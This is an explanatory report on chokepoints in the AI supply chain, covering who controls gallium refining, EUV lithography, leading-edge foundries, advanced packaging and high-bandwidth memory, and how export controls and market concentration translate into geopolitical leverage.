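# Chokepoints in the AI supply chain: control of hardware, energy, interconnect and standards

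## What a chokepoint is and how the AI supply chain fits together

Artificial intelligence depends on a long chain of physical inputs: refined metals, the machines that make chips, the chips themselves and the electricity that powers them. At several points in this chain, one company or country supplies nearly all of what everyone else needs. Such a point is a chokepoint if buyers cannot replace the supplier quickly and a cutoff would hurt them far more than it would hurt the supplier.

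The term "chokepoint" comes from geography. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) lists the Strait of Hormuz, the Strait of Malacca and the Suez and Panama canals as the traditional examples, narrow passages where a local disruption can raise energy prices and shipping costs around the world. Governments now use factories and refineries as chokepoints too. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China has restricted exports to the United States of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips.

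### From refined mineral to AI service

Economists call the raw-material end of a supply chain upstream and the end nearest the customer downstream. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint by the State University of New York economist Akimitsu, give market shares along the AI chain, mostly for 2024 and 2025. The chain has about ten steps.

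1. Refineries turn ores and industrial by-products into pure materials. China makes 87 percent of the world's silicon metal and 99 percent of its primary gallium.
2. Wafer makers grow purified silicon into crystals and slice them into thin discs, the wafers that will carry the chips. Five firms make about 90 percent of them.
3. Designers lay out the circuits of an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, an American company with no chip factories of its own, sells about 86 percent of accelerators. Chip designers in turn need design software and ready-made circuit blocks, which come mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and Arm.
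4. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Nikon and Canon, the other two large lithography firms, have not brought one to market.
5. Foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, turn the patterned wafers into finished circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and its management said in 2024 that 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators use its technology.
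6. Memory makers stack thin memory chips vertically to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the accelerator quickly. SK Hynix of South Korea has about 57 percent of this market; Samsung and Micron have the rest.
7. Packaging plants join the processor and its memory stacks into one working accelerator. TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that accelerators require.
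8. Links and switches, together called the interconnect, let thousands of accelerators exchange data while they train a single model. Nvidia sells these too, alongside its chips.
9. Data centers house, power and cool the machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 percent of the market for cloud infrastructure, meaning computing that customers rent. Electricity comes from local grids and has no dominant world supplier.
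10. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models and sell access to them. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many companies' models, the largest provider had 19 percent of usage in July 2026.

These companies also invest in and buy from one another. ASML holds 24.9 percent of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, and it has invested in Mistral, a French model developer. Nvidia has agreed to buy any unsold capacity through 2032 from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner.

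A buyer with a choice of suppliers at one step can therefore still depend on a single supplier at another. Google designs its own accelerators, the TPUs, which are a real alternative to Nvidia's chips at step 3. But ASML supplies the lithography machines for every maker of AI accelerators, so a buyer who chooses TPUs still depends on ASML at step 4, and very probably on TSMC at step 5.

### Three tests for a chokepoint

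Most dependence on foreign suppliers gives nobody much leverage. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) sets three tests for a true chokepoint. A single country, or a coalition of close allies, must hold a dominant share of the market. Substitutes must be unavailable in the short term. The controlling side must also be able to hurt the target badly while suffering little itself.

Fishman thinks a chokepoint requires a market share close to monopoly. Nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar, Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. American tariffs don't meet this requirement. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13 percent of world imports, so a country that lost the American market entirely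 could still sell to nearly 90 percent of the world economy. Brazil and China both exported much less to the United States in 2025 but still set annual records for total exports.

A high market share gives little power if other producers can start up quickly. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and domestic factories met less than a tenth of demand. As Covid-19 spread, China restricted exports to supply its own people, and American stores ran out of masks. By the summer masks were plentiful again, and within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. China had dominated the market without holding a chokepoint, because masks are simple and take little capital to make. New rare earth supply takes much longer to start. A typical mining project needs nine years to reach production, and even US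 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's optimistic forecast is that breaking China's hold on the supply chain will take two years.

Fishman uses Canada as an example of missing asymmetry. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot reroute its pipelines, but American refineries and power grids also need Canadian supply. One economist estimates that a 25 percent tariff on Canada would cost each American household about $700. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate was 3.1 percent. With rare earths, the costs are lopsided. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut American GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. That estimate comes from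 a model and deserves some suspicion, but the asymmetry would still be large even if the estimate were ten times too high.

The tests leave a fair amount to judgement. Fishman does not say how long the short term lasts, and an input that passes today may fail once a competitor's factory opens. Asymmetry is also harder to show for AI chips than for rare earths, because banning exports of an expensive product costs the seller a lot of revenue.

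A bottleneck, unlike a chokepoint, is an input whose scarcity limits total output, whether or not anyone can decide who receives it. Electricity is the clearest case in the AI supply chain. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to figures that Akimitsu cites, and no foreign government can change that wait to favor its allies. Gallium is nearly the opposite case, because it is plentiful and limits production only when Beijing withholds it. New capacity anywhere relieves a bottleneck, but it weakens a chokepoint only if it is outside the controller's reach. Some inputs are both bottlenecks and chokepoints. When orders exceed what a sole manufacturer can make, that manufacturer or its government chooses which orders to fill first.

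### Denying access and watching the traffic

Control of a central point can also yield information. Farrell and Newman, two political scientists, described both uses in a 2019 article in *International Security* and called them "weaponized interdependence". They argue that networks tend to concentrate. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join, so new banks choose the one that most others already use, and over time most of the traffic runs through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency or profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to shut out an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") or to read what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The second term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody.

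Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could make SWIFT hand over information and cut off particular banks. On the internet, the United States could monitor data without help from allies because so much of it passed through American companies and territory, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering that another country be disconnected. Farrell and Newman conclude that to exploit a hub, a state needs suitable laws and agencies at home as well as jurisdiction over the hub.

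This account fits some steps of the AI chain better than others. A cloud platform is much like SWIFT because its operator can suspend customers and see who is renting how many accelerators. A gallium refiner knows little beyond its own orders. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Gallium has only one large supplier, so a government can deny it to others, but that power comes from the lack of substitutes, not from a network.

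In 2019 the examples were mostly American. Farrell's *The Weaponized World Economy* later described an age in which other powers also have chokepoints and are starting to use them against the United States.

### Measuring concentration on one scale

Specialists in minerals, chips and cloud computing tend to use different units to report how concentrated each step of the supply chain is. Akimitsu converts all of these to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they review mergers. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu's score of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory fits shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent (3,249 + 484 + 441). Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would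 be just as concentrated, in this case 2.4.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | Usage on OpenRouter |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | Market tracker |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | Market tracker |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | Market tracker |
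| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Market tracker |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | US Geological Survey |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Sole maker |

The broad pattern of low concentration near the customer and very high concentration in several of the physical inputs is probably right, but the individual scores are less reliable. The preprint's single author relies for several layers on commercial market trackers and on proxies. Cloud revenue stands in for computing capacity, and one routing platform stands in for the whole market for models. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) describes that market as tending toward concentration. Some scores also contain less information than they seem to. The packaging score of 8,100 is the square of a 90 percent share for TSMC, so if the true share were 80 percent, the score would drop to 6,400.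 The scores are conservative in one respect, because Akimitsu leaves the squares of small unnamed suppliers out of the sum, which makes each score a lower bound if the shares are correct.

A more serious problem is that the table counts suppliers in two different ways. The gallium score treats China as one supplier, however many companies refine the metal there, while the memory score counts individual firms. Because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, counting memory by country would raise its score from 4,174 to about 6,600. Which count matters depends on the risk, because companies set prices but governments impose export bans, which would normally bind every firm in the country.

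A high score does not establish a chokepoint either, because the index is relevant only to the first of Fishman's tests. The American mask market in January 2020, for example, would have scored at least 5,600 by country because three-quarters of its masks came from China.

### Why lost supply matters more than price

A monopolist usually exerts power by raising its price, but for most upstream inputs this gives it little leverage. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that unit cost by θ percent. Akimitsu takes this result from the standard theory of cost minimization and writes it as ∂ln C/∂ln p = θ, where C is unit cost and p is the input's price.

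Suppose gallium makes up 0.01 percent of the cost of a chip. If its price rises tenfold and the chip maker uses the same amount, the chip costs 0.09 percent more. On a $30,000 accelerator that is $27, too little for anyone to cancel an order. But if the chip maker cannot buy gallium at all, it cannot make the chip. The smaller an input's share of the cost, the less a price rise matters, but a small share does not reduce the threat of a cutoff.

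An input that costs so little per chip is also cheap for the buyer to stockpile. Further downstream, however, accelerators are a large part of what a data center costs, so Nvidia's gross margins, which the OECD reports are over 70 percent, add substantially to its customers' costs. Electricity is an intermediate case, because it is the largest single category in the cost of running a model but a small part of the total once the hardware is included.

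### How much power a market share gives

The force of a threat to cut off supplies depends on how well the target could manage with the remaining suppliers. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a dominant country's power over another country as the loss that the target's firms would suffer without the inputs the dominant country controls. The dominant country can demand no more than that loss, because the target would do better to refuse a larger demand.

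The central piece of their calculation concerns the basket of foreign versions of an input that a country buys. Let w be the share of that basket which the dominant country can withhold. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily buyers can replace one supplier's version with another's; it must be above 1 for the formula to work. Losing the supplier multiplies the price index of the basket by

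(1/(1 − w))^(1/(s − 1))

The price index is the cost of getting the same productive value out of the basket as before, using only what is still on sale. Working the formula through for three shares and two elasticities gives these multiples:

| Share withheld | Hard to substitute (s = 2) | Easy to substitute (s = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.5 times |

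Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services, but warn that such elasticities are notoriously hard to estimate. They also note that broad categories can hide high shares in narrow inputs such as rare earths. An average over all goods is a poor guide for an input like an EUV machine, which has no near substitute. For the concentrated parts of the AI chain, the left-hand column is probably the better guide, and even it may be too mild.

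That column shows that power falls quickly when a near-monopoly first faces a little competition. A new supplier that cuts the controller's share from 95 to 85 percent lowers the multiple from 20 to 6.7, while a drop from 50 to 40 percent lowers it only from 2.0 to 1.7. Clayton and colleagues argue that, in finance, an alternative provider with 10 percent of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure from the United States and its allies, without becoming dependent on the newcomer. They see the same reasoning in "China + 1", the rule of thumb that a Western manager should keep at least one supplier outside China.

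Governments exposed to chokepoints seem to have reached a similar view without using the formula. After American sanctions on Russia in 2014, China launched its own system for clearing payments in its currency, which now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. Fishman doesn't consider it a serious challenge to the dollar and thinks Beijing wants it as insurance that it could expand quickly in a crisis. The formula implies that such insurance is very valuable even while it remains small. Using a chokepoint therefore tends to weaken it, because each use gives other countries another reason to pay for an alternative.

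Domestic production also limits the price rise from a cutoff. If the elasticity is 6 and the controller has 95 percent of foreign supply, a cutoff would raise the price index by about 80 percent in a country that buys all of the input abroad. If the country bought only a fifth abroad and made the rest at home, the rise would be about 8 percent, using the full version of the formula and the paper's usual assumption about how well home and foreign goods replace each other.

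Two assumptions make these figures understate the damage from a real cutoff. The formula measures the damage after buyers have rearranged all their purchases, so it describes the medium run. In the first weeks, a factory has only what is in its warehouse. The formula also holds prices constant, on the reasoning that the target country's orders are too small to move the world market. That is reasonable for Vietnam or Colombia, but not for the United States or China. If either lost its main source of an input, a supplier with 5 percent of the market would have to multiply its output many times over to fill the gap. How much it could help would depend on how far and how fast it could expand, and chip factories and refineries take years to build.

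## Lithography machines and leading-edge chip factories

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern from a plate called a mask onto a wafer, shrinking the image on the way. The wafer is coated with a chemical that changes where light strikes it, so the factory can wash part of the coating away and etch the silicon underneath. A finished chip needs dozens of patterned layers, each lined up with the ones below. Shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns, and ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (billionths of a meter).

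### How an EUV machine prints a circuit

EUV light is hard to make and steer. ASML's *Light & lasers* describes the process, as does *What EUV lithography is* from TRUMPF, the German company that builds the laser.

1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber at 70 meters per second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake shape.
3. A much stronger pulse turns the pancake into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each. The plasma emits EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.
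4. A curved mirror collects the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the light travels through a vacuum and the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses.
5. The light reflects off the mask, and more mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the wafer.

The mirrors have to be extremely smooth. If one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimeter high, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*.

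A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process, and ASML gives 0.25 as its physical limit. A realistic value of 0.3 produces these results:

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Smallest feature |
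|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| Newest EUV ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Immersion machines, the older type, get their large aperture from a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The switch to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14 but the aperture by a factor of 4, so resolution improved by a factor of about 3.5. Even at the physical limit of k, an immersion machine cannot print features finer than 36 nm in one exposure.

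These sizes don't match the names chipmakers give their processes. A "5-nanometer" chip has few if any 5 nm features, and lithography expert Chris Mack says in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that such names "have almost no meaning".

### What repeated exposures cost

A factory without EUV can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and expose the wafer once for each. Two exposures that print alternate lines can in principle halve the spacing. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, used this method to make the 7-nanometer-class processor that analysts found in a Huawei phone in 2023. Its latest process comes closer to 5-nanometer chips but still packs circuits less densely than the established 5-nanometer processes from TSMC and Samsung.

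By Mack's rule of thumb, three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and EUV is cheaper when four or more are needed. Each extra exposure also adds a chance of misalignment. Designers can allow for this by leaving more room around each feature, but then the chip gets bigger and fewer fit on a wafer. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips that work, at about 40 percent for repeated immersion exposures against the usual 80 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If that is right, a Chinese factory has to process two wafers to get as many working chips as a competitor gets from one, even before counting the larger chips.

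Micron, an American memory maker, made competitive memory chips without EUV by designing them around its older DUV machines. But memory consists of the same structure repeated many times, which is easier to print than a processor, and Micron has since adopted EUV. Mack doubts that 3- or 2-nanometer processors could be economically viable without EUV. A government that wants domestic chips for security reasons may still accept bad economics for a long time.

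### Why ASML is alone

ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercially available chips made with its EUV machines came out in 2019 (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). US national laboratories did some of the early research in the 1990s with money from a consortium led by Intel, and ASML later joined the consortium.

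The light source alone took decades to develop. A dim source requires longer exposures, so a machine that costs about $250 million processes fewer wafers per hour and takes longer to pay for itself. ASML's early demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and its supplier Cymer had reached only about 40 watts by 2013, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML bought Cymer, an American company, that year. The sources in commercial machines now produce more than 600 watts.

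A competitor would have to replace ASML's suppliers too. The German company TRUMPF makes the laser, and Carl Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors, which take months to produce. ASML cannot easily replace Zeiss either. But Zeiss has no other buyer for complete EUV optics, since no other company makes the machines, so neither can gain much by threatening the other.

### Who can stop a sale

An EUV machine needs Dutch assembly, German optics and American components. None of these countries could build the machine alone, and any of them could in principle stop production. Exports need a Dutch license, so in practice the Dutch government decides which ones to allow, under heavy American pressure.

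Reuters reports that that pressure began in 2018. The following year, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a partisan newsletter, adds that the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale directly. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

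The United States has since given itself more legal power. It imposed sweeping controls on chipmaking technology in 2022 and later extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. Under that rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The Dutch added the best DUV machines to their restrictions in 2023. In September 2024, they also replaced the United States as the licensing authority for two older immersion models.

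In the years between the EUV ban and the DUV restrictions, Chinese chipmakers kept buying the DUV machines that were still legal. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. By late 2026, Chinese factories had at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as three years earlier, according to an estimate cited by Hindustan Times. A ban on new sales does not affect machines already in China, but they still need spare parts, software updates and maintenance from ASML.

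The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, targets both sales and servicing. It would give allies 150 to 240 days, depending on the version, to match American restrictions on most of the remaining DUV trade. After that, the US would apply its own rules to their companies. The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. A late change replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement that companies get American permission.

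Supporters of the bill call DUV lithography the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, also argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market, whatever the West sells. Opponents reply that a ban would speed up both. Chinese suppliers already have over a quarter of the country's market for chipmaking tools, up from under a tenth in 2021. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese competitor could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, so a ban would tighten supplies worldwide.

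Restricting EUV machines costs the controlling side far less than restricting DUV machines. ASML never had EUV revenue from China to lose, while DUV and servicing brought China's share of its revenue to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. By Fishman's test of asymmetry, EUV is the better chokepoint. DUV controls would hurt China more widely, but ASML would lose some of the income that pays for its research. Beijing could also retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials, which would add to the controlling side's losses.

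### China's own machines

China has started to make immersion DUV machines. In July 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first five have gone out to customers, according to *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026). ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Potkin's source said the Chinese machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts similarly said that a handful of machines tells us little about reliability over thousands of wafers. Still, even mediocre machines would give Chinese factories an alternative if ASML had to stop selling to them.

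Chinese EUV lithography is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the project, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines and the second-hand market. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The sources mainly blamed the optics, because the team could not get mirrors like those from Zeiss. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

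More recent news does not support earlier dates. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography. The same month, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, displayed a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts and could reach the market in three to five years. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The startup also appears to measure its output at the plasma, before any light is lost at the mirrors, which would make the gap with ASML look smaller than it is.

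*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Their view is compatible with a first chip in 2030, because a prototype can print a chip once, slowly and with salvaged parts, long before anyone can build dozens of machines that run day and night. ASML needed 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips, and the same pace would take China to 2043. China will probably be faster, because it knows that the method works and has ASML veterans to help. But ASML is still improving its machines. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, the company plans a 1,000-watt light source and sees a clear path to 1,500 watts. The mid-2030s seem a reasonable guess for a usable Chinese machine, with a lot of uncertainty either way.

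### Taiwan's chip factories

Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processor manufacturing at 92 percent, which implies an HHI of at least 8,464 by country. The 92 percent figure comes from a 2021 study, before TSMC opened its Arizona plants, so it is probably somewhat too high now.

Customers cannot leave TSMC quickly, because engineers lay out each chip to fit one foundry's process. To move to Samsung or Intel, the other big makers of advanced processors, a customer has to redo much of the layout, order new masks and test the result, which often takes more than a year. The new foundry also needs spare capacity, and a leading-edge factory takes years to build and equip.

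TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024 with a 4-nanometer-class process, about one generation behind its best in Taiwan at the time. Intel and Samsung make advanced processors in the United States and South Korea, but neither has attracted nearly as many outside orders as TSMC. The Arizona plants reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC, which also dominates the packaging that comes next. Even so, a modest shift in location could matter a great deal. By Clayton and colleagues' formula, with an elasticity of 2, losing a supplier with 92 percent of the market multiplies the cost of the input by 12.5, compared with 5 for a supplier with 80 percent.

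Taiwan's government is in a poor position to use this chokepoint against Washington because it relies on American support for its defense. The United States, however, used it against Huawei in 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to the company, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

A war, a blockade or an earthquake could cut everyone off from Taiwan's chips at once. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. These totals include lost trade and financial turmoil as well as missing chips, and they are rough because the events have no precedent. In the war scenario, China lost about 17 percent of its GDP and the United States about 7 percent, so Beijing could not deny the world Taiwan's chips without large losses of its own.

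## Chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A processor die from TSMC cannot run a large AI model on its own. It holds about a hundred megabytes of data, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may take up 70 gigabytes or more. The weights have to be stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, and advanced packaging connects the two.

### Joining a processor to its memory

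Tiny vertical connections run through the memory dies in an HBM stack. The test stacks in *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) had dies 50 micrometers thick, with copper pillars 20 micrometers wide between them. Heat and pressure fused the joints, and engineers checked them with X-rays.

TSMC joins these stacks to processors using CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* gives the order of the steps.

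1. TSMC makes an interposer wafer, a silicon base with fine wiring on top and metal-filled holes reaching down into it.
2. Machines place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on this wafer and bond them through microscopic solder bumps.
3. TSMC thins the wafer from below until the metal-filled holes show.
4. It adds larger solder bumps to the underside and cuts the wafer into separate units.
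5. It bonds each unit to a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the computer.

Each memory stack has 1,024 data connections, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4. Ordinary packaging cannot fit that many into the available space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two processor dies to eight stacks, so one bad bond can waste many good parts.

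Memory is also the most expensive part of an accelerator. *Sangam* (2025) estimates that an H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, costs $12,324 to make, including about $10,560 for six memory stacks and $486 for the processor die. These figures come from an academic cost model, but even if each stack cost half as much, memory would make up about three-quarters of the total. A rise in HBM prices therefore adds substantially to the cost of an accelerator, unlike a rise in gallium prices.

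### How many accelerators a packaging line can make

Analysts usually quote packaging capacity in wafers a month, so converting it into accelerators depends on how many packages fit on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². TSMC measures packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure (858 mm²). TSMC's version of CoWoS for large packages entered volume production in 2024 at 3.5 reticles, according to its *CoWoS®*. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, packages of 5.5 reticles are now in mass production, and TSMC claims a yield above 98 percent for them.

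Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that put capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, and a target of 227,000 in 2027. The table assumes square packages, a 3 mm unusable rim, a 98 percent yield and one package size per wafer.

| | 3.5 reticles | 5.5 reticles |
|---|---|---|
| Package area | 3,003 mm² | 4,719 mm² |
| Wafer area divided by package area | 23.5 | 15.0 |
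| Whole packages that fit | about 15 | about 10 |
| Working packages per wafer | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| Monthly output at 106,000 wafers | 1.6 million | 1.0 million |
| Monthly output at 227,000 wafers | 3.3 million | 2.2 million |

About a third of the wafer goes to waste because large squares fit badly into a circle. Larger packages also absorb much of the new capacity. If TSMC more than doubles its wafer output while its customers move from packages of 3.5 reticles to 5.5, the number of accelerators rises by only about 40 percent, though each one is more powerful.

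As a rough check, the research firm DIGITIMES expects the world to ship 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them, and forecasts total CoWoS demand of 2.165 million wafers, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. That works out at about 10 accelerators per wafer, though some of those wafers carry other kinds of chips. The capacity figures are less certain. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* cites Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about a fifth more than the estimate used here.

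### Why memory speed limits AI

Language models generate text in word-pieces called tokens. To produce each token, the processor has to read essentially all the weights of a standard model from memory. If the weights take up 70 GB and the memory delivers 8 TB a second, as Blackwell's does, a single user gets at most about 8,000 / 70 = 114 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

With many users, the chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for everybody. It must also read a separate set of stored notes on each user's conversation, known as the KV cache. For n users, the limit becomes

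tokens per second for each user = bandwidth / (weights + n × cache per user)

Suppose each cache takes up 1 GB. Blackwell's eight stacks hold 192 GB, which leaves room for 122 users beside the weights.

| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 113 | 113 |
| 16 | 86 GB | 93 | 1,488 |
| 64 | 134 GB | 60 | 3,821 |
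| 122 | 192 GB | 42 | 5,083 |

Serving 122 people at once multiplies total output by 45, while each person waits less than three times as long for a token, so AI services group their users' requests. Memory remains the limit even in the last row, where the processor would use less than a fifth of its arithmetic capacity at one byte per weight. Longer conversations need larger caches, so fewer users fit and each token requires reading more data from memory. Designers respond by adding memory. TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages hold up to 12 memory stacks, and the company plans packages with 24 by 2029.

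### Three memory makers and a shortage

SK Hynix, the HBM market leader, and its rivals Samsung and Micron also make the ordinary memory used in phones, PCs and servers. Both kinds start on the same sort of wafer. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so shifting production to HBM removes more gigabytes of ordinary memory from the market than it adds of HBM.

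In March 2026 the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said that the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20 percent short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. A month earlier, the research firm Gartner had forecast that memory and storage prices would rise 130 percent by the end of the year and that PC shipments would fall 10.4 percent. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year to 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 80 percent, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

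New factories are on the way, but slowly:

- SK Hynix plans to bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of a much larger site at Yongin into full operation in 2027.
- Samsung expects to open its next memory factory at Pyeongtaek by 2028.
- Micron expects the first output from a $9.6 billion HBM plant in Hiroshima in 2028.
- SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a plant in Indiana that it wants to make a major American source of HBM by 2030, as Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports.

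At the Indiana ceremony, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that the shortage would last until the end of 2030, and the company repeated the forecast in October. He has a motive to predict a long shortage, because customers who expect one sign long contracts at high prices. But his company's own plans make the forecast plausible. *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says* (James, June 2026) reported a target that amounts to growth of only about 15 percent a year, while TSMC aims to double its packaging capacity in one year.

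The OECD, however, describes the market for ordinary memory as highly cyclical, and several large factories are due to open at about the same time. Demand could also weaken. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix shares had lost about half their value since mid-year because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. The shortage may well ease in 2028 or 2029, or sooner if the big cloud companies cut their budgets. Investment can fix this kind of shortage because three experienced companies know how to expand production.

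### How contracts decide who gets chips

In a normal year, the order in which AI developers receive packaged chips depends largely on who reserved capacity early and could afford to commit to it. No government directs the allocation. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, including the large cloud companies. The agreements typically run for five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. They already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and companies without a contract have to compete for the rest.

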